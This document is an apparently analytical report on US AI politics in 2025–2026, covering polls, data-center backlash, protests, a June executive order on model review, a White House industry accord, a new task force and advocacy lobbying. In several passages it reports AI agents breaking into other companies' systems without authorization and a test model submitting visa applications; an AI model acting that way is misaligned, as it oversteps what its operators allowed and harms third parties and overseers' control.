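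The two polls used different questions, so the change from 64% to 58% does not mean opposition fell. The first poll suggests that most people already had doubts in October 2025, before the Statement could have persuaded them.

An independent October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans how high they thought various risks from AI were. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports the results, which help show how much weight these doubts deserve.

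| Possible effect of AI | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

One in three people considered extinction a high risk. That is a lot for a risk so extreme, but about twice as many were worried about jobs. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to consider extinction a high risk (40% versus 24%).

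Data centers did far more than superintelligence to make AI an election issue. An August survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% opposed having one in their community. The researchers asked for reasons in people's own words, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) lists the most common:

- 28% mentioned harm to the environment, such as the use of water.
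- 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life.
- 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills.

The distrustful group may be the closest to the Statement's supporters. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Most of the other reasons would apply equally to a data center that didn't run AI.

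The two kinds of concern are still connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. The finding does not show which opinion came first.

The public's unease about AI also includes concern about children, which politicians often raise. NDTV Profit reported that after the election, Representative Valerie Foushee promised to regulate AI chatbots and Representative Ben McAdams warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

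### How much did AI matter to voters?

In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centers an important factor in their vote for Congress, with 23% saying "crucial" and 33% saying "major" (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Yet a New York Times/Siena poll in October found that less than 1% considered them the most important issue, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Gallup's respondents ranked them tenth of 11 issues.

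These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living and also disliked a planned data center would be among the 56% but not the 1%. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that only 4% of voters named AI as their first or second issue, compared with 46% for the cost of living.

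The exit poll question also combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about electricity prices counted the same as one who feared extinction. The results therefore cannot show how many people voted on AI safety.

NBC found that two-thirds of voters expect AI to do more harm than good. That is better evidence of a general mood, though the figure may be a little high. The Cato Institute cites figures of 55% to 58% in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, and 57% of adults in the ABC News poll called AI bad for society.

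Public concern about AI seemed to grow. In polling by Navigator, a progressive research group, the share of people who named AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21%. That is still a minority, and some of them may have been thinking of jobs or power bills rather than superintelligence.

### Did campaigning move policy?

The Statement had no visible effect on the White House in the months after its release. By the end of January 2026, the administration had allowed H200 sales to China, ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws and sped up military adoption of AI. If tens of thousands of signatures could change policy without outside events adding pressure, they should have done so in those months.

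The clearest change among the companies came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. OpenAI disclosed the hacks on 21 July 2026, and the employees' letter appeared a week later. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

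The size of the marches also suggests that protests were not the main cause. The largest took place ten days before OpenAI's disclosure. The next march, in September, drew only dozens, although the breach had given people a new reason to attend. Bloomberg's post-election report, carried by NDTV Profit, linked the year's growing concern to data center construction and a series of AI-enabled hacks.

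Campaigners may still have influenced what people in the industry proposed once they were alarmed. The group Stop the AI Race had been demanding a coordinated pause since at least March. In January a journalist had asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, and the group's website quotes his answer, "I think so." The employees' letter also addresses companies' reluctance to slow down alone. But developers had thought about that problem for years, so they may not have needed activists to suggest a coordinated pause.

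Congress responded to similar pressures. The founders of the House's AI safety caucus cited the July breach, and Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. Lori Trahan's planned audits for recursive self-improvement address the November protesters' main concern, though the protesters wanted a ban.

Public pressure had its most direct effect on data centers, because residents could often vote on them or lobby a town council. Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures in November, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), and more than 500 jurisdictions had already adopted moratoriums or bans. (Other counts differ slightly.)

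A shortage of data centers could slow frontier developers somewhat, but it is a poor substitute for safety rules. A local ban on data centers does not require anyone to test a model, and companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute cites the $15 billion expansion that Google announced in Malaysia as an example.

### Less attention to autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons received much less public attention over the same period, except during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The San Francisco marchers did not ask for limits on military AI, although one of their signs called AI itself a weapon of mass destruction. More people probably opposed autonomous weapons than paid attention to them. When Ipsos surveyed 28 countries for Stop Killer Robots before the 2025 shift, about three in five people opposed using such weapons. This poll was also commissioned by campaigners, and it does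 not show how many people think about the subject unprompted.

Employees were the exception. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Although its signatories came from only two companies, the letter had about three-quarters as many as "Pacing the Frontier" had by August.

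The weapons letter achieved less than "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, but later endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. The difference is probably that the weapons letter asked employers to refuse terms that an important customer wanted, while "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to prepare for a future decision that would affect all companies.

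Religious leaders have been more specific about weapons than about superintelligence. At the G7 summit in 2024, Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Diplomats had been discussing these weapons for a decade, so he could support an existing proposal.

Low public attention may be less of a problem for the military agenda than it seems. The Cato Institute opposes broad AI regulation, yet it named guardrails on surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons as a potentially positive bipartisan measure. Narrow limits on what the government may do appeal to some people who would reject new rules for companies.

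### Do the campaigns exaggerate?

ABC News reported that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In October 2025, his AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit the company.

A critic can accept that the risk is real and still object to how campaigners describe it. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction in advance, and researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. A book title claiming that everyone will die leaves little room for that uncertainty. If several more generations of models arrive without a disaster, officials may stop listening to warnings, including well-supported ones about hacking or biological weapons.

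Trazzi answers that the heads of AI companies describe the risk in similar terms, which is partly true. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that it would not be safe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the admission is weaker evidence than it looks, but it still makes the concern harder to dismiss as a fringe idea.

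Critics also say a pause would only help whichever company or country ignored it. Protesters such as Callender reply that this is why they want a treaty. Tom's Hardware was skeptical because training a model requires only a data center with the right hardware and is hard to see from outside. Chip tracking might help governments verify such a treaty, but neither the Statement nor the marchers' main demand deals with verification.

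Campaigning can also alienate the officials who would have to act. When protesters block doors and demand that a company close, it is easy to treat the whole movement as extreme. David Krueger, who leads a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, doubted that the November protest would even influence Anthropic's employees. Organizers have tried to avoid a partisan image. Hunter Glenn, who helped organize the September march, said AI safety should be a bipartisan issue, and Bannon, whom Trump's voters know, signed the Statement.

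Trump revoked Biden's order nine months before the Statement appeared, so these campaigns probably did not cause the administration's hostility to AI rules. The administration's own "beat China" message also did poorly with the public. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that it had not resonated "in places that it really needed to". Republican officials therefore had a political reason to reconsider their position on AI even if they disliked the protesters.

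## Why did the administration partly change course in 2026?

Security concerns probably did more than voters' unease to change the administration's approach. By June 2026 an AI model was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. The administration responded with a review process for unreleased models, an accord with six companies and a new task force. Its policy changed only partly, because none of these measures imposed an enforceable duty on developers.

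### The June order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would work together to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. He also wanted small organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks to get AI tools to defend themselves.

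The rest of the order mostly deals with new models. Agencies had until 1 August to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and officials can help select those partners. Trusted partners get a model before the public does, so the government may see it well before the last 30 days leading up to public release, which is when many accounts say the review happens.

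Trump almost signed the order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical version after inviting top AI executives. It is unclear how much the text changed before he signed it. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* (eWeek, 2026), the May order would have given officials 90 days to review a model. Yet *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. They could both be right if the review period was one of the few changes, or if the 90 days came from an earlier draft.

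The White House avoided presenting the order as regulation. Trump signed it without a ceremony, and the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS (2026).

Agencies had apparently designed the review framework by early September but kept it confidential. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classified tests would let the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public. While the tests and the framework stay secret, outsiders cannot tell how many developers take part or what happens when a model does badly on the tests.

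### The accord and its first deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
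- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method, so until the companies develop those standards, each can choose its own auditor and tests. Two companies could both announce a successful audit even if one auditor had tested the controls for weeks and the other had only read about them.

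Little in the accord was new. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to. That makes the commitments easier to keep, but the accord may have changed little for the most careful companies. It could matter more for a developer that had no outside auditor.

Nine weeks later, on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a schedule for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is supposed to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

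### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump confirmed on 4 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer and former securities regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The task force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office.

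The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. At the meeting, its leaders commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

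Michael's task is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Michael's role is a little awkward because he negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, and the government is still fighting the company in court. A developer may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to a department that might use it as a reason to drop them as a supplier. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes.

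The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it is mainly meant to coordinate cases against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. It took over the staff and open work of an AI task force that the department had announced in January, apparently the one Trump wanted to challenge state AI laws. The administration may therefore be asking developers for more safeguards while the same officials try to overturn state laws that require them.

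### What stayed the same

Trump kept arguing against regulation. He said the United States should not "stifle" AI, and in late September he ruled out slowing it down. He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that the police and courts can deal with people who misuse AI. Clayton made a similar argument to the Wall Street Journal, saying, "The risk of not being first is high." If dangerous abilities are coming anyway, a country that has them first gets more time to prepare its defenses.

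Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". But it has no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model (Outlook India, *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). The text does say that turning the steps into laws or regulations may make sense "over time".

The government may still have indirect ways to enforce these promises. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a developer that announced an independent audit and never had one. The Justice Department's task force will also work on guidance for judging companies' compliance programs, which prosecutors can consider when deciding whether to bring charges. In the same month that Trump ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public access, which might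 make developers feel less free to refuse a voluntary review.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The White House does not describe any of this as a reversal. Its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. Trump again criticized Biden's "bureaucratic constraints" in the order. His reasons for changing course therefore have to be inferred mostly from the timing and scope of each step.

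The best explanation for the June order is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in existing code that Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access to it. As Klare explains, experts soon realized that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or soon would. Restricting one model would not help for long, so the United States also had to repair its software faster. The clearinghouse and the early access for trusted partners are both meant to speed up those repairs, and the order's tests measure only cyber abilities.

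The July incidents came too late to explain the order Trump signed in June, but they may help explain the accord. The companies promised that their models would not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, which is what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. This promise would have been odd if officials had been worried only about criminals using AI. The Force's work on incident reports and "model control" is also consistent with concern about models acting in unintended ways.

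These incidents also brought loss of control back into federal policy, after the White House had left it off the 2025 Action Plan's list of risks to test. The agent that broke into a website during a test was far from an unstoppable superintelligence, but its operators had not authorized the break-in, and officials no longer had to rely on predictions to take the problem seriously.

The companies' wishes explain the form of the new policy better than its timing. In their July letter, employees had asked for government help with tools for slowing AI development, but under the accord companies would design their own controls. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step". Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more cautious, and said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Companies that had just disclosed serious failures also had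 a selfish reason to sign, since Congress might decide that it did not need to act if they had a voluntary accord.

The election probably influenced when and how Trump announced the accord. He signed it five weeks before the vote, at a meeting that the Associated Press said was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended, though he had no role in carrying out the accord. But impressing voters was probably not the White House's main aim, since it held no signing ceremony for the June order and kept the review framework secret. Officials also kept working on the accord after the election, though perhaps partly because Democrats were about to take over Congress and planned to investigate how companies disclose incidents.

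There is less evidence that advocacy caused the change. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in February that "the political winds have shifted in our direction", but he attributed this mostly to increasing AI capabilities. In June his group called on Congress to make the new review mandatory, citing the "wake-up call" from Mythos, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026). Congress had not done so by early December. Advocates may have contributed more by supplying ideas. They had spent years arguing for outside audits and testing before release, so officials who suddenly needed a policy could use their proposals.

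The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also had an influence, mainly on the June memorandum on national security, in which Trump gave agencies more control over their AI suppliers. Neither the June order nor the accord sets limits on autonomous weapons or on how the armed forces use AI. The administration changed course because of concerns about what models might do to computer systems, which officials could address without limiting their own use of AI.

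### How does the review compare with the duty Trump revoked?

The June order was the first time Trump himself had ordered a process for evaluating frontier models before deployment, and it invites comparison with the reporting duty he had ended 16 months earlier. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluation, but that understates the work of CAISI, which was already testing unreleased models by agreement with developers.

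| | Biden's reporting duty | Trump's review process |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures, who holds the weights, and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | During planning and development | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
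| Risks covered | Biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, among others | Hacking |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | No |

Trump's process lets officials learn more about a model's hacking abilities than Biden's duty did, because they can test the model themselves instead of reading the results of tests that the developer chose and ran. They have help from an agency that has expertise in hacking and can use secret information. A threshold based on ability is also better targeted than one based on computing power, because a small, efficient model may be dangerous and a large one may not be.

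However, developers cannot apply this threshold before training, as they can with a computing threshold, because nobody knows how well a model can hack until there is a model to test. If the developer does not bring the model to the government, officials may not learn of its abilities in time. The public computing threshold also gave every company the same notice of what the government expected. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute supported the June order as a step in the right direction but worried that it was too vague about how the NSA would choose models.

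Biden's reporting duty gave officials much earlier warning because it covered companies' plans. Early warning matters because a model can cause harm before release, as in the July incidents. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent them. The accord partly addresses this problem, since it covers training as well as deployment and includes biological and chemical threats. But the audit reports go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require the company to share them with the government.

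If the administration carries out all its plans, the government could get the models from the June review, incident reports from Michael's system, and some knowledge of companies' controls from the accord. This would be more useful than the reports Biden received, but it would depend on every leading developer continuing to cooperate, and the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to stop.

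The government also received less information in the meantime. From January 2025 no developer had to report its training plans or how it protected its model weights, and CAISI did not announce testing agreements with several leading developers until 2026. If Biden's proposed rule for quarterly reports had applied from the start of 2025, officials would have had about five rounds of reports by the time Trump signed the June order, and could have used them to track how quickly hacking abilities were improving across the industry. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI may have given the government some warning about Mythos anyway, so the reports might not have made much difference in that case.

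The government could still recover some of this information. The Commerce Department kept its authority to send companies compulsory surveys, and Clayton's task force is supposed to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force could therefore propose a new survey of frontier developers in February without going to Congress.

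## Where did advocates move their effort?

After January 2025, groups working on frontier AI put more effort into defending state laws, pushing for limits on chip exports and winning over conservatives. Campaigners against autonomous weapons mostly kept the strategy they had adopted by 2023. The 2025 policy change probably led the frontier AI groups to fight federal preemption of state laws, but several of these groups were already expanding before Trump returned to office.

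### Weapons campaigners had already turned to New York

Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons turned to the UN General Assembly before US policy changed in 2025, so the change cannot explain that move. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC already wanted a binding treaty while Biden was president. Because a few states kept blocking progress in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), supporters also took the issue to the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called for a treaty in October 2023 and have since renewed that call.

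That route became less useful to campaigners in 2025. The 2024 resolution had led to informal talks in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. But the text the First Committee approved that November arranged no further talks and urged the CCW to finish its own work, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The coalition was disappointed and urged states to start negotiating in 2026 "with all those who are willing to do so", wording that leaves room for a treaty outside the CCW.

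Campaigners still pressed for action through the CCW. Four days before its Review Conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch blamed years of stalemate on states "weaponizing the consensus-based decision-making" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The stalemate began before the 2025 shift, and Russia has done more than the United States to cause it.

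The conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the legal advocacy group Lex International, called this "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Africanews. Frustration like hers may lead more campaigners to favor separate negotiations, but those talks would need a government to host them, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions.

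### What the lobbying records show

Organizations that lobby the US government must disclose which issues they lobby on and roughly how much they spend. The figures below come from filings by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), Encode (2025) and the lobbying firm Allegiance Strategies (2026), and from summaries by Legis1 and Congress.wiki (*Future of Life Institute*).

| Organization | Federal lobbying began | Amounts disclosed |
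|---|---|---|
| American Security Fund, a nonprofit for AI safety and biosecurity | September 2023 | $30,000 to one firm, second quarter of 2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 2024 | $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024; $2.81 million in total by early 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | By mid-2024 | About $450,000 in total by March 2026 |
| Encode | March 2025 | $50,000 in the second quarter of 2025 |

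Three of the four were lobbying before the 2025 shift. AI lobbying in general also grew faster before the shift. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the share of federal lobbyists working on AI rose from 17% in 2023 to 24% in 2024, but only to 26% in 2025.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) changed what it worked on more clearly than how it worked. In 2024 it lobbied on the bill that funds the Commerce Department and helped lead the coalition that wanted Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute. Days after Trump took office in 2025, ARI still hoped the institute would survive under a new name. By 20 February the administration was targeting the institute in mass firings of recently hired staff, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

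The group then lobbied on the tax and spending bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. It also helped organize a letter against the moratorium from 260 state lawmakers, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. This is the best example of advocates moving their effort because of the change in Washington, since without the moratorium there would have been nothing to oppose.

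Its lobbying budget may have grown as well. If the $2.81 million covers the seven quarters to the end of 2025, the average is about $400,000 a quarter, well above the $230,000 it disclosed for the third quarter of 2024. But the total may include payments to outside firms that are counted differently in the third-quarter filing.

Encode started as a youth group and had worked mainly on state laws. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Encode's federal registration took effect on 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The filings don't include a reason, but the timing suggests that Encode was responding to Trump. The veto in California could also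 have persuaded it to try Congress.

Encode also lobbied on the defense bill. It wanted provisions on a military research program for reliable AI, and it wanted some Pentagon purchasing rules to include policies that reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction. These proposals would make the Pentagon's AI safer without limiting which weapons it can build.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's fastest growth came before the 2025 shift. Its revenue rose from about $0.7 million in 2023 to $3.6 million in 2024, and its spending from about $0.1 million to $2.4 million, according to Siviq, a site that summarizes nonprofits' tax returns. The fund supported the Banks–Schiff antitrust bill in 2026, but the bill was new, so this doesn't necessarily show that the fund moved its effort.

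Of these groups, PauseAI and ControlAI changed their central demands the least. PauseAI had called for a global pause since 2023, and in 2024 ControlAI published a plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Both groups were asking for far more than Biden's reporting requirement before it was revoked, so the revocation cannot be the reason they wanted a halt.

### One institute, both agendas

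The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons since at least 2015, before its 2023 pause letter. Its later campaigns focused more on superintelligence and on seeking support from organizations that can mobilize their own members. According to Longterm Wiki, it launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026, and more than 150 organizations signed it, including the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation) and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

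It is unclear whether the institute moved money away from weapons to do this. Its federal lobbying falls under AI policy in general, and lobbying is a small part of its work. The whole $450,000, even if spent in one year, would be about 2% of its 2024 revenue of $21.3 million.

### How much did new donors matter?

New donors explain the move into elections better than they explain the lobbying. A political action committee tied to Americans for Responsible Innovation raised only $91,661 in the 2023–24 election cycle, according to Longterm Wiki. By mid-2026, Public First's network had raised more than 800 times that amount, much of it from Anthropic.

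According to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, Anthropic said it donated because "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed efforts to mobilize people on AI, and it did not "want to sit on the sidelines". The 2025 policy change may also have contributed, because the administration's support for preemption gave both networks more to fight over.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which launched in 2025, complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) only partly support him. Anthropic, which has lobbied on safety standards and export controls, disclosed $2.11 million of federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's $1.53 million. But Steinhauser is right that independent groups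 have little money. At the spending rate it disclosed for spring 2025, Encode would need more than ten years to spend what Anthropic spent in those three months.

### Win over officials, or organize against them?

Some advocates prepared for a Republican administration before Trump took office. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration*, an Effective Altruism Forum post prompted by the 2024 election result, predicted that national security would dominate AI regulation and advised changing the strategy and framing of safety projects accordingly.

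Advocates had other reasons to change approach. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the dispute over SB 1047 had made it harder for them to present themselves as neutral experts, because any congressional aide could quickly find out which side they had taken.

Encode built a broad coalition that came to include socially conservative groups, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. In *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass...*, Encode's founder described her approach to such an uncertain situation: "If you do everything, you will win." Encode and a similar group, the Secure AI Project, also hired lobbyists in Republican-led Nebraska within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

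The fight over the 2025 moratorium gave this coalition its best result. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who later forced the vote against the moratorium, at first accepted a compromise. LawAI then published an analysis suggesting that the compromise text might not do what she wanted, and other groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis called her office at the same time. She then dropped the compromise. Safety groups could supply the legal argument, but Bannon and Davis had more influence with Trump's supporters.

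Republican politicians had their own reasons to object. Seventeen Republican governors told congressional leaders they could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The safety groups may therefore have joined a revolt that would have happened without them.

In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht warned that this approach could backfire. He wanted safety advocates to make peace with the "tech right", the technology investors and executives around Trump, because he expected worse AI policy from any populists who replaced them. A populist might support a ban on chatbots for children but have no interest in testing frontier models.

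Events since then have not settled the argument. In 2026 the administration moved toward testing and audits, as supporters of cooperation had hoped, but it did so mainly because of what new models could do. Public opposition helped protect state laws but did not lead to any binding federal limit.

### The alliance with China hawks

Chip controls gave safety groups a way to work with Republicans who would not support requirements for American developers. According to Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a January filing lists the defense bill and several chip bills, including the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act, alongside bills on child safety and jobs. The American Security Fund's issues now include the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and a 2024 bill on exports of critical technology. Because that last bill dates from 2024, the group's interest in export controls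 probably predates the 2025 shift.

Another group's filing connects chips to superintelligence more directly. The issues listed in Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 include "uncontrolled superintelligence", funding for research on AI alignment and control, and eight bills on chips or export enforcement. The lobbyists it names include Chris Stewart, who helps lead Public First.

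This alliance creates a problem for anyone who wants an international halt. Advocates who tell Congress that the United States must stay ahead of China are repeating the administration's main argument against slowing American developers. A group that wants a treaty also needs China to believe that the United States would accept limits. The conflict is smaller for chip tracking, which could help verify such a treaty. Not every frontier group made chip legislation a priority. Encode's filing for spring 2025 lists no chip bills, although the Chip Security Act was already before Congress.

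### Should advocates give up state laws for a federal one?

People who agreed on most of the rules they wanted for frontier developers disagreed about preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Leicht favored a deal in which Congress would pass narrow federal rules for frontier AI and override state laws in return. He later argued in *The Flood* that the broad coalition had made such a deal nearly impossible, because child safety groups, unions and populists would not give up state laws for rules on frontier models alone. He thought the fight might have scared sponsors away from the Obernolte–Trahan bill, though he doubted the bill would have passed even without it.

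In *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim replied that safety advocates were "negotiating from a position of strength" because voters wanted AI regulated. He would accept federal preemption of state laws in exchange for federal rules on transparency, a law establishing CAISI and perhaps a testing regime, provided the preemption covered only those issues. Parents' groups could then keep their state laws on chatbots, and the coalition would have less reason to split.

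The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 came close to that offer, but even this narrower deal would require Encode to give up much of what it had won by helping to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The November election made waiting more attractive, but a federal law still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and xAI's lawsuit could weaken the state laws before one passes. Advocates who expect dangerous models within two years therefore have more reason to accept a narrow deal now than those who expect them in ten.
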